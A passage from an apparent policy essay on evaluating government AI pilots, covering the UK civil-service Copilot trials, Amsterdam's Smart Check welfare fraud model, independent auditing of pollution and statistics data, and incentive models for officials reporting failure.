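From 30 September to 31 December 2024, 20,000 British government employees in twelve organisations received licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gives the well-known result that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

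The number comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered near the end of the trial. They estimated their average daily time saving by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts assigned each answer the midpoint of its band, or 60 minutes for the top band, and averaged the results. No band let users report that Copilot had slowed them down, so the average could not have been negative.

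The people who replied were probably also keener users. Only 2% of them had never used the tool, while usage records suggest that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who did not reply had saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is too harsh, but the survey doesn't show by how much. The Government Digital Service acknowledged part of this, warning readers to weigh self-reported savings against other research and saying that it could not identify how people spent the time they saved.

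One of the twelve organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, evaluated its own share of the trial, 1,000 licences, as Thomas and Woolgar (2025) describe in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), relies mainly on diaries in which employees recorded each task they did with Copilot in one week of November, how long it took, and how long it would have taken without it.

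The department then asked employees whether they had used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task without it. Suppose an employee spends half an hour making slides with Copilot and thinks they would otherwise have taken two hours. The apparent saving is 1.5 hours. If the employee threw the slides away, or made them only because Copilot was available, the department recorded a loss of half an hour. This correction cut the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6. For generating images, it turned a saving of 1.5 hours into a loss of 0.5. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

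To check the diaries, researchers watched eleven employees do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst marked the work without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports better and in under 13 minutes, against more than 41 for the others. In Excel they were slower (about 25 minutes against 21) and less accurate (1.5 out of 5 against 2.7). With two or three people in each group, these results are little more than anecdotes, but they cast some doubt on the self-reported time saving on data analysis.

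The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and the colleagues without licences whom it consulted had noticed no improvement. But the department said that productivity gains had not been a key aim and that it had collected little data on them. It also had no measurements from before the trial. The trial therefore left open whether Copilot raises productivity.

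Employees in both evaluations liked Copilot and believed that it saved them time, especially on writing. The messages differed because the cross-government survey turned those beliefs into one number, 26 minutes, that anybody could multiply, and had no step that could reduce it. In the business department's evaluation, the diary could record lost time, and analysts asked separately whether saved time had led to more work being done. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the cross-government trial as evidence of significant productivity boosts, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. Microsoft's *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, a page promoting an event about the trial, lists the 26 minutes under the label "Independent Evaluation".

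Neither evaluation specified what saving would be too small to justify the licence fee. The business department came close to a proper experiment by giving about 300 of its licences to a random sample of staff, but it asked only licence holders for diaries, so it could not compare the sample with staff who were not selected. The random recipients were also less cooperative. They returned about 54 usable diaries from roughly 300 licences, compared with about 246 from roughly 700 volunteers, who had agreed to join the evaluation in exchange for a licence.

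### A comparison group in 2026

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on both. Its analysts surveyed 1,716 of the department's 3,549 Copilot users and 2,535 employees without licences, chosen to match the users' grades and business areas. They then adjusted for differences in job, personal characteristics and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

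| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Who received them | Staff across twelve organisations | About 70% volunteers, 30% drawn at random | First come, first served, often through managers or colleagues |
| Comparison group | None | Eleven people, in interviews and set tasks | 2,535 survey replies |
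| Could Copilot have come out slower? | No | Yes, task by task | Yes, against non-users |
| Result | 26 minutes saved a day | Small savings on most tasks, productivity unknown | 19 minutes saved a day |

The Department for Work and Pensions used a comparison group, and its estimate of time saved was seven minutes lower than the earlier one. The two estimates cover different staff and tasks, though, so the gap may have other causes. The department also acknowledges that it had no measurements from before the trial, relied on what people reported and could not fully correct for keen staff getting the licences. Its positive result is still stronger evidence than the earlier one, because the comparison could have shown that users were no faster than their colleagues. The department could have improved the design by letting staff apply, drawing names at random and using the unsuccessful applicants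 as the comparison group.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare office built Smart Check, a model similar to the fraud model. It gave each new application for social assistance a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and sent the high-scoring applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it did investigate and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

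The city also had to define bias, and the first version of the model shows why it should do so before seeing the results. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, which looks like bias against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch had done nothing wrong, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch. An official who could choose the measure afterwards could report bias against either group. The city chose the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because the harm comes from unnecessary investigations.

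The city then tested the model on nearly a year of past applications, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as Westerners. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found the reverse pattern, with women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often. Data scientists then gave some past cases more weight in the model's training, and the gap between nationalities nearly vanished.

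For a few months in mid-2023, the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model sent more people to investigators and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men.

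Lighthouse Reports found that in the live pilot, unlike the earlier test, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human also reviewed each application. But if those reviewers saw the model's verdict first, their decisions were not an independent comparison.

It is also unclear whether 1,600 applications are enough to establish a 22% gap. Suppose half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the 800 men and 122 of the 800 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. A government that wanted to keep the system could have called this result statistically insignificant and continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, instead put the burden of proof on the system, saying that the city could not "definitely"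 say that the model was not discriminating. A written criterion should state whether an inconclusive result counts for or against the system.

Amsterdam had decided in advance to test the model for fairness and accuracy, but apparently not which results would end the pilot. De Koning's team wanted about twelve more months. Their request was reasonable, since the city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the score at which the model flagged someone, although the new bias had no such easy fix. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's final end to autumn 2024. A different alderman could have granted the twelve months without breaking any rule.

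Several things made it possible for Amsterdam to publish the failure. When journalists asked for the code and documents early in 2023, the city handed them over immediately because it was confident that it had built a fair system. By the time the bad results arrived, burying them would have been difficult. The city later ran the journalists' own tests on the confidential pilot data and gave them the totals. Dutch politicians also knew the damage hidden bias could do, because a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which hit nearly 35,000 parents, had brought down the government in 2021. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The sums were also modest, an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and no national target depended on Amsterdam's success.

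The project's official records are much less clear. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. It still contains the pre-pilot claims that the model picks cases better than staff do and treats groups more equally, and it has no pilot results. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes the pilot as having had positive results on its chosen measures before the council's concerns ended it. An official in another city who relied on these pages would conclude that politics had ended a good system. A publication plan set before the pilot should therefore cover the records that other governments will consult, as well as the announcement.

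Stopping the pilot also sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city itself had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

### Objections from practice

Ministers like to choose pilot sites, and mayors dislike losing a draw. A phased rollout makes random selection easier for them to accept. Suppose thirty cities are eligible and ten start each year, in an order the ministry draws by lot. In the first year the ministry compares ten cities with the twenty still waiting, and in the second year twenty with ten. Every city eventually gets the measure if it works. But a schedule of waves can look like one of the roll-out timetables that Wang and Yang counted, so each wave should start only if the previous one met the criterion. Waiting cities may also buy the system early on their own, and once the last wave has joined,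 no cities are left for comparison.

A ministry that insists on both rich and poor sites can pair similar cities and toss a coin to decide which city in each pair gets the pilot. Five pairs allow only 32 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value rises to 0.031, but close pairs make the comparison more precise.

Lotteries in public services are less unusual than officials sometimes assume. *Lessen uit het Amsterdamse Experiment met de Bijstand* describes how, between 2018 and 2021, Amsterdam randomly assigned volunteers on social assistance to extra attention, more freedom to make their own choices, or the usual treatment. Utrecht ran a similar study, which *Onderzoek Weten wat werkt* (Verlaat, de Kruijk and colleagues, 2020) describes as one of a series of Dutch experiments that separate teams carried out within a research framework set by the social affairs ministry. These lotteries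 assigned people rather than cities, so they are weaker evidence that mayors would accept a lottery among cities.

AI systems change during a trial. Microsoft added AI "agents" to Copilot partway through the British trial, and the evaluators left them out of their analysis. If a ministry freezes the version, it tests a product that nobody will buy. If it allows updates, it may not know which version produced the result. One answer is to repeat short trials, and the cheapest way to do that is to keep the comparison running. A city could permanently send a random one in ten claims to inspectors without the model's advice, and compare the two groups again after each major update. Smart Check lost this kind of comparison when the model began doing the screening.

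Repeating short trials costs money, because the city has to keep the old process running. Short trials also miss harms that develop slowly, such as inspectors losing the skill to judge a claim unaided. Each trial is too small to catch rare errors, although the city can combine results from several. Some trials will raise false alarms, so the city should treat a single bad quarter as a reason to investigate further, unless the harm that quarter exceeds the set limit.

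Spillovers across borders are the hardest problem, because many companies operate in both pilot and comparison cities. If a pilot city requires platforms to label AI-generated images, a national platform may label them everywhere. The comparison cities then improve as well, and the rule seems to achieve nothing. If a city instead restricts a risky AI service and the provider moves next door, as polluting factories did around the smart-city pilots, the rule seems to achieve more than it did. A ministry can leave a gap between pilot and comparison places, or choose whole provinces by lottery. But mainland China has only 31 provincial-level units, so each group could have no more than about 15.

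For some rules, the city is the wrong unit to test. A platform could show labels to a random half of its users nationwide and learn within weeks whether labels change what people believe or share. This experiment would not show whether platforms label the images when no evaluator is watching. Finding that out still requires a search for unlabelled images.

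## Taking measurement away from the officials being judged

Even when a pilot sets its criteria in advance and chooses its sites by lot, somebody still has to count the results. In the city with the fraud model, the benefits office counts its own errors and the supplier keeps the logs. A ministry could instead use outside auditors, machines, its own staff or the public. Most of the evidence on these arrangements comes from pollution and economic statistics, where researchers can compare the official record with a second one.

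### Auditors who don't depend on the plant

A third-party evaluator does not run the pilot, but it may still need the pilot's organisers for its next contract. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with pollution audits. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

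Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and chose about half at random for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
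- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The table shows how many readings of soot and dust from boiler chimneys fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

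| | Auditors' reports | Engineers' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Auditors chosen by the plants reported 93% of these readings as within the limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more honestly for the plants the researchers assigned to them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

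The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most harshly. This result is less secure than the one on honesty, because the reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, and air pollution alone did not fall significantly. Honest reports probably mattered to the plants because the regulator acted on reports of high pollution. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten.

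Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution did jump when pay for accuracy began. The repeat checks also become more of a threat the more an auditor cheats. If each reading has a 20% chance of a second visit, an auditor who invents ten readings has a chance of

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

that the engineers will check at least one of them.

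### Sensors that report directly to the centre

Before 2012, Chinese cities measured their own air pollution and sent the figures to the central government, which did not validate them. Between 2012 and 2014, the government connected the monitoring stations to a network that reports their readings every hour to the public and the central government. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compares readings just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10, a measure of fine dust, immediately rose by 35%. Satellite measurements did not jump, so the air had not suddenly become worse, and the equipment for measuring PM10 had not changed.

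Part of the improvement came from a stricter rule about missing data, which raised the minimum for a daily average from 12 hours of readings to 20. Suppose the air measures 80 for half the day and 160 for the other half, so the true average is 120. Under the old rule, a city could drop the 12 worst hours and report 80, but under the new rule it can drop only four hours and report no less than 112.

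Under-reporting was common but uneven. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) reports that the published version of the study found an average increase in reported pollution of about 30%, with increases in more than 70% of the cities that had separate estimates. Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer and more polluted cities had hidden more. Correcting every city's old figures by the same percentage would therefore have been unfair to the honest ones.

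Some officials then tampered with the machines. In Xi'an, the environment ministry had hired a company from another city to maintain a station that local officials were not allowed to enter. According to a case summary on InforMEA, a portal for environmental law, an official obtained the key and memorised the password when the station moved in February 2016. The official and a colleague then repeatedly stuffed its samplers with cotton yarn. Courts sentenced seven people to between 15 and 22 months in prison, according to Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018).

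*City told to correct problems of false air data* (China Daily, 2018) reports that people in Linfen, Shanxi province, tampered with six automatic air-monitoring stations more than 100 times in about a year. Officials can also change the air around a station without tampering with its equipment. *What Bad Air?* (Caixin Global, 2018) reports that during a smog in late 2017, the government of Shaoyang, Hunan province, sent two trucks to spray water vapour near two stations.

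A city can also influence the readings legally by cleaning up near the sensors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that automation reduced pollution near the stations by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. The citywide effect was small and not statistically significant, according to a summary in the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025). The study also found 121 official documents from 72 cities that set out measures near the monitors, such as traffic restrictions and dust control. Cities whose leaders had better promotion prospects did more of this. So did cities that had manipulated their data before automation, which suggests that some officials switched from manipulating data to cleaning up near the monitors.

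Predictable timing has a similar effect. Some American air monitors run only once every six days. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air near these monitors is significantly worse on the other five days.

### Operators chosen and paid by the centre

After automation, city environment bureaus still maintained the stations. To remove them from this work too, the ministry paid six private companies to operate nearly all of the national stations from 2016. It divided the country into 12 lots that mixed distant provinces, so that no company would become too close to local officials. The design resembles Gujarat's in that the payer is central and monitors are not chosen locally.

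Cities found a way around the reform. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studied city contracts with these six companies, which also sell monitoring equipment and services. Once a company took charge of a city's stations, its chance of winning a contract from that city in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five companies. Before the reform, the average chance for all six was 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, and Fisman and colleagues found no effect where leaders had passed the age limit.

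After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3% to 5% less pollution, according to the 2025 version of the paper, but satellite readings did not change significantly. These cities also penalised fewer polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that the collusion undid 65% to 130% of the improvement the reform had brought in these cities.

This evidence is indirect, since nobody has a record of a company agreeing to lower its readings in return for a contract. A city might also hire a company because its engineers are already there, which would explain the contracts but not why reported pollution then fell without a matching change in the satellite data. The satellite data are imprecise, though, and could miss a small real improvement.

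The ministry could have barred the operators from other business in the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues speculate that it did not do so because a ban might have discouraged companies from bidding. The same trade-off would arise with AI, where the few companies able to audit a government system may also want to sell one.

### Central staff in the counties

In 2005, the National Bureau of Statistics placed survey teams in 40% of China's counties to collect data on prices, incomes and harvests. The bureau appointed and paid the teams, while county leaders controlled the ordinary statistics offices. In 2009, it also gave the teams the job of checking local figures and reporting falsification directly to the centre. County leaders could face penalties up to dismissal, even for failing to notice serious falsification.

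Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, compared counties with and without teams from 2005 to 2018, using night-time light to estimate real growth. The reform cut the exaggeration of annual growth by 0.58 percentage points, about 5% of counties' average reported growth. That reduction is about a third of the 1.8-point gap that the tax study found nationally after 2010.

From 2005 to 2008, before the reform, the teams were already independent of local leaders, but they had no duty to look for false figures, and reported growth in their counties did not change. They made a difference only after the centre told them what to look for and attached penalties to what they found. Even then, they had less effect where leaders had more to gain from promotion or where local institutions were weak. Nian suggests that officials in such places may interfere with the teams or collude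 with them.

Honest figures may also have improved how leaders spent their time. After 2009, governments in counties with teams put more emphasis on attracting business and on market reform, and bank lending and the number of new firms rose. Nian argues that when falsifying growth becomes more dangerous, leaders put more effort into producing it. An AI pilot could work similarly, because an office that can't hide a poor fraud model has more reason to fix it.

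The statistics bureau later took over calculating provincial GDP, starting with the figures for 2019. The provincial figures for that year added up to slightly less than national GDP, after years of exceeding it by several per cent. But the calculation still starts with returns from firms, and moving it to Beijing does little if local officials can still influence those returns. In 2026, officials in Changtai were making firms file false ones.

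Extra checks by local bodies are weaker still. Xinhua reported that Guancheng, a district of Zhengzhou in Henan, responded to the scandal over outside investment with five levels of verification. The firm reports, a department reviews, someone visits the site, auditors check, and discipline inspectors supervise. If the district's own offices carry out the last four, they all answer to the leaders who would look good because of the figure.

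### Evaluators hired by the government they assess

In 2014 the State Council began to commission outside bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to evaluate how well its policies were being carried out. These evaluators work for the central government, which needs to know the results. A city that hires a university to evaluate its own AI pilot also calls this a third-party evaluation, but the university works for the government being evaluated. Studies that test the accuracy of either kind of evaluation are hard to find.

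Environmental testing shows the risk of leaving testers unsupervised. In April 2026, inspectors in Shenzhen found that a testing company had issued three reports with moisture readings for which it had taken no samples, according to an order by the city's environment bureau. Their evidence included video footage of the tests.

The State Council tightened the rules for testing companies in its environmental monitoring regulations, in force since January 2026. The companies must work independently, may not take assignments that might conflict, and must keep records that let an inspector trace each result. A company that falsifies data can face a fine of up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000) and a ban from the business. Officials may not hint that they want false data, or retaliate against anyone who refuses to produce them.

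However, the regulations still let a polluter choose and pay its own tester, as in Gujarat before the experiment. They also do not define a conflict of interest, so it is unclear whether the operator of a city's air stations may sell that city other services. The fine for accepting conflicting assignments is at most 200,000 yuan, which a company could recover from one profitable contract.

The United States has a similar problem, even though no party committee decides promotions there. Under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, states can test new approaches in "demonstrations" that the federal government approves and helps to fund. The states arrange the evaluations. By 2015, demonstrations accounted for roughly a third of federal spending on Medicaid.

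The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed a selection of these evaluations in *Medicaid Demonstrations* (2018). Many had serious limitations and lacked results on important parts of what the state was testing. One cause was that the federal agency had required a full final report only after a demonstration expired, so a state that kept renewing its demonstration could postpone the report for years. The agency also ran its own evaluations, but it had to narrow a large one partly because states were slow to supply data, and it had no policy for publishing the results.

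A state has a reason to judge itself leniently, because a poor evaluation could threaten its federal money. The federal agency could have demanded better evidence before each renewal, but for years it did not.

### Reports that bypass the hierarchy

The central government can also get information from outside the chain of offices, through environmental inspection teams that visit provinces and take complaints from residents. In May 2026, a Shenzhen resident complained about noise from a college's air-conditioning. The district's environment department measured 56 decibels at night, against a limit of 50, and the college had to stop using the outdoor units by the end of the month. The city published the finding and the remedy in its list of complaints, so the resident could see whether anyone had acted.

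The district still did the measuring. That is fairly safe when the complaint concerns a college, but if a resident complained about the fraud model, the benefits office might end up investigating itself under the same procedure. The 12345 hotlines, which take complaints about public services, have the same weakness because local governments run them. An inspection team would have to examine at least some of these complaints itself.

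Outsiders can sometimes take the measurements themselves. In 2008, the US Embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles on Twitter. They were usually higher than the official figures, and Greenstone and colleagues describe the public doubt that followed as one of the reasons for the automated network. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021) compared US readings with Chinese government readings in five cities from 2015 to 2017 and found that the government stations under-reported pollution when the air was bad.

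Few outside monitors have the protection an embassy has. The 2026 regulations allow only the national and provincial environment authorities to publish official air-quality information, and forbid anyone to publish such information illegally. This stops a city from issuing flattering figures, but it may also deter a researcher or a residents' group with a cheap sensor. Journalists can add detail but often publish late. Caixin Global's account of the Xi'an case relied on court papers and appeared seven months after the sentences.

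Censorship affects which complaints stay online. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found that Chinese censors often left criticism of officials online but removed posts that might bring people together to act. One claimant's angry post about a stopped payment might therefore stay up, while a post that organised 300 such claimants could be removed, and the ministry would lose the evidence that the errors were widespread.

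Direct reports from firms and users avoid some of these problems. The ministry could require every letter that stops a payment to include a central address for appeals, and could ask rival suppliers and former caseworkers for evidence. The people reporting have their own interests, since a rival wants the contract and a claimant may in fact have committed fraud. Their reports can help an auditor decide where to look, but can't replace a random sample.

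### Four decisions in an AI pilot

For the fraud model, a ministry would have to decide who holds the system's logs, who draws the sample, who pays the auditor and who may publish.

The logs record which claims the model flagged and why. The ministry could require the system to send a copy to an outside body as it makes each decision, as the air stations do. Less intrusively, the city could keep the logs and send the outside body a daily "fingerprint", a short code calculated from the file. If anyone later alters an entry, the file no longer produces the same code. A fingerprint can't reveal the digital equivalent of cotton in the sampler, an entry that was false or missing from the start. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing two systems. If the payment office stopped 4,000 payments in a year and the log shows 3,600, somebody has to explain the other 400.

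The auditor, not the city, should draw the random sample of claims, and only after the city has decided them. If caseworkers know beforehand which claims an auditor will read, they can take special care with those, much as cities clean the air around a pollution monitor. The audit dates should also be unpredictable.

A central fund could pay auditors a flat fee and assign them to cities by lot, with a second auditor repeating a fifth of the checks. The fee has to cover the work. Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 checks, which at an hour each is nearly two years' work for one person. If the winning bid covers two months, the auditor will probably not do the checks. The contract should also bar the auditor from other work for the city or the supplier during the audit and for some years afterwards. Otherwise the city can offer the auditor a later contract, as cities apparently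 did with the operators of their air stations.

The auditor could send the full report to the ministry and the city on the same day and have the right to publish it after 60 days. The city could attach a reply and ask the auditor to remove personal details, but it could not block publication. Publication would also help residents. When Chinese cities automated their air monitors and the public saw more accurate readings, online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply, though government information campaigns at the time may explain part of the rise. Similarly, a claimant who knew that the model made mistakes would have more reason to appeal.

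The ministry that launched the pilot should not measure the results, since it also wants the pilot to succeed. The national audit office or the statistics bureau would have less at stake. But neither is independent of the central leadership, and a central body can shelve an unwelcome result as easily as a province can, as happened to Green GDP. Publishing the results is the main protection against that.

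These arrangements suit a system that makes thousands of similar decisions. They help much less with a rule whose effect is hard to count, such as a duty to assess an AI product's risks before sale. An auditor can confirm that a firm wrote the assessment but must judge whether it was any good, and cities and firms will dispute that judgement.

### The risks of central data collection

An air monitoring station records dust, but a fraud model's log contains people's incomes, illnesses, addresses and family circumstances. A central copy of every city's logs would be valuable to thieves, and a single breach would expose all the cities. Officials could also use it for other purposes. For example, a central agency might collect a full copy of the facial recognition logs from Chongqing's "traffic brain" only to check whether the system shortened journeys, but the copy could also give it a record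 of where residents had been.

In a country where the police and the censors have wide powers, residents have few ways to prevent such reuse. Some people entitled to benefits may decide not to apply, which would harm them and make the pilot's figures look better by removing difficult cases.

Complete logs also expose caseworkers to scrutiny. If a central office can see every time a caseworker overrules the model, some will stop doing it to avoid attention, as the bid evaluators in Zhejiang may have done. The logs would then overstate how often caseworkers agreed with the model, and the ministry would lose the human judgement it needed for comparison.

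The ministry can reduce these risks because checking a system rarely requires all the data. A sample of 3,000 claims is 0.03% of the claims in a national system that handles ten million. Auditors can read those files in the city's offices, with names removed where possible, and take away only the counts. The outside body can hold the fingerprints of the logs without being able to read the logs themselves. The law can forbid other uses of the audit data and set a date for deleting it, although residents would need a court or regulator willing to enforce these rules against the government.

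Auditors who sample only 3,000 claims will probably miss an error that affects a few dozen people in the whole country, such as claimants with an unusual kind of disability. A full central copy of the records might reveal the error if someone looked for it. A ministry has to decide how much surveillance of everyone it will accept to find harm to a few, and the people whose records it would copy should have a say in that decision.

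## Rewarding officials who report failure

Auditors can check a city's recorded figures, but the people running a pilot often know it is failing before the figures show it. In the city with the fraud model, inspectors may stop trusting the model's flags within weeks. A ministry learns of this early only if officials volunteer it, and the threat of punishment gives them little reason to.

Staying silent breaks no rule, and Zhou Xueguang argued that severe penalties can even lead superiors to help hide a problem. The economists Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, give the example of police departments, where officers have wide discretion, discovery of a problem brings severe punishment, and bad news almost never travels upward. They add that a police chief may gain little from knowing what goes on below. A ministry about to extend a measure nationwide has far more to gain from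 knowing.

### Paying for an early warning

Levitt and Snyder model a superior who gives a project to an agent but cannot see whether the agent works hard. The agent then privately learns how likely the project is to succeed and reports this to the superior, who decides whether to cancel it. If the project continues, both learn how it ends.

A superior can get honest warnings without paying extra as long as the warnings do not change the project. The superior can set one reward for success and a lower one for failure, and pay them regardless of what the agent predicted, so the agent gains nothing by hiding a bad forecast. A ministry that receives a warning could do something similar by letting the pilot run to its planned end and delaying its plans for other cities.

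Cancelling the project is more expensive. Nobody finds out how a cancelled project would have ended, so an agent who worked hard looks the same as one who did not. The agent also needs a reward for the warning itself, or it would always pay to predict success and hope. If failure brings no reward and the superior cancels every project whose chance of success is below z, the rewards must satisfy

reward for a warning = z × reward for success.

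An agent whose project has a chance below z then does better by giving the warning.

Suppose a ministry gains 50 if a pilot succeeds and loses 50 if it fails. If the official in charge makes little effort, the pilot's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the average is one half. Hard work costs the official 1 and makes high chances more likely, so that a chance of 80% is twice as likely as one of 40%, and the average rises to two-thirds. Since hard work adds one-sixth to the average chance of success, it is worthwhile for the official only if success is worth at least 6 more to them than failure.

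If the ministry cancels every pilot with a chance of success below 50%, some of the hard work goes into pilots that never finish. Working hard then improves the official's prospects only half as much, so the reward for success has to double to 12, and the reward for a warning has to be 6.

| The ministry cancels pilots with a chance | Reward for success | Reward for a warning | Average reward paid | Average value of the pilots | Left for the ministry |
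|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | None | 4.0 | 16.7 | 12.7 |
| Below 25% | 7.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 18.8 | 14.0 |
| Below 50% | 12 | 6 | 8.5 | 20.8 | 12.3 |

The ministry does best with the middle rule, although it then continues some pilots that will probably fail. Levitt and Snyder prove more generally that a superior who wants hard work should commit to continuing some projects that it expects to lose money on, because cancelling all of them gives subordinates less reason to work hard.

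The commitment is hard to keep because the ministry will want to cancel a pilot once it knows the pilot has a 40% chance of success, and officials will expect that. In the example, a ministry that would cancel does slightly better by not asking for warnings, since 12.7 is more than 12.3. Levitt and Snyder suggest letting the agent decide whether to cancel, with the same rewards. The ministry could let a city stop its AI pilot and guarantee it the reward for a warning if it does.

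If a fraud-detection model is wrongly stopping people's benefits, a ministry should not keep it running to preserve an official's motivation. It has to offer the higher rewards or accept less effort. The incentive model also assumes that the superior sees how every continued project ends and controls the agent's reward. But without a comparison group, a ministry may never learn whether a pilot worked, and the province, not the ministry, decides the mayor's next post.

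### Tolerating early failure

Fear of failure also affects which measures officials are willing to try. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models an agent who chooses in each of two periods between a familiar method, a new one and not working at all. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds 45% of the time at first, but 80% of the time once it has succeeded. An agent who uses the familiar method twice can expect 1 success. An agent who starts with the new method, and returns to the familiar one if it fails, can expect

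0.45 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 1.085 successes.

Even when trying a new method is better over two periods, an agent whose superior judges only the first will choose the familiar one. Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging experiments pays nothing for early success. It tolerates early failure and rewards later success, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

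The superior should reward early failure itself only if it is good evidence that the agent tried the new method. In the example, a first failure is only 1.1 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one, while two successes in a row are 1.44 times as likely, so the superior should reward the successes. If the new method succeeded only 20% of the time at first, failure would be the better evidence. Rewarding failure also tempts the agent to do nothing, so the superior has to add a large reward for later success.

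Experiments are worth more when others can use the results. A pilot is an extreme case, since one city tries the measure and about 300 others could learn from it. But the mayor alone bears the risk of failure, and usually leaves office before any long-term reward could arrive.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe and a site in the business district, which earned a reasonable profit. The best site was near a school, but it needed a very different recipe. Ederer and Manso assigned participants at random to different pay schemes:

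| Pay | Participants | Share who ended at the best site |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds | 47 | 80% |
| As above, but the game ends after round ten if profits are low | 71 | 45% |
| As above, with a payment to those whose game ends early | 78 | 65% |

Paying people for all their profits, including early ones, made them cautious. In the first ten rounds they tried a different site about half the time, compared with 82% for those whose early profits did not count. People on a fixed wage explored more than those paid for all profits, but they were less careful, and only 55% of them kept full records of what they had tried. The threat of ending the game early removed most of the benefit of not counting early profits, and the compensation payment restored part of it.

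The experiment assigned participants at random and found large differences, so it is good evidence that tolerating failure encourages people to experiment. But the participants played for about an hour and earned $24 on average, with no career at risk. The computer also recorded every profit, so nobody could hide a failure, and the results don't show whether tolerance makes people report honestly.

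### How large a reward honesty needs

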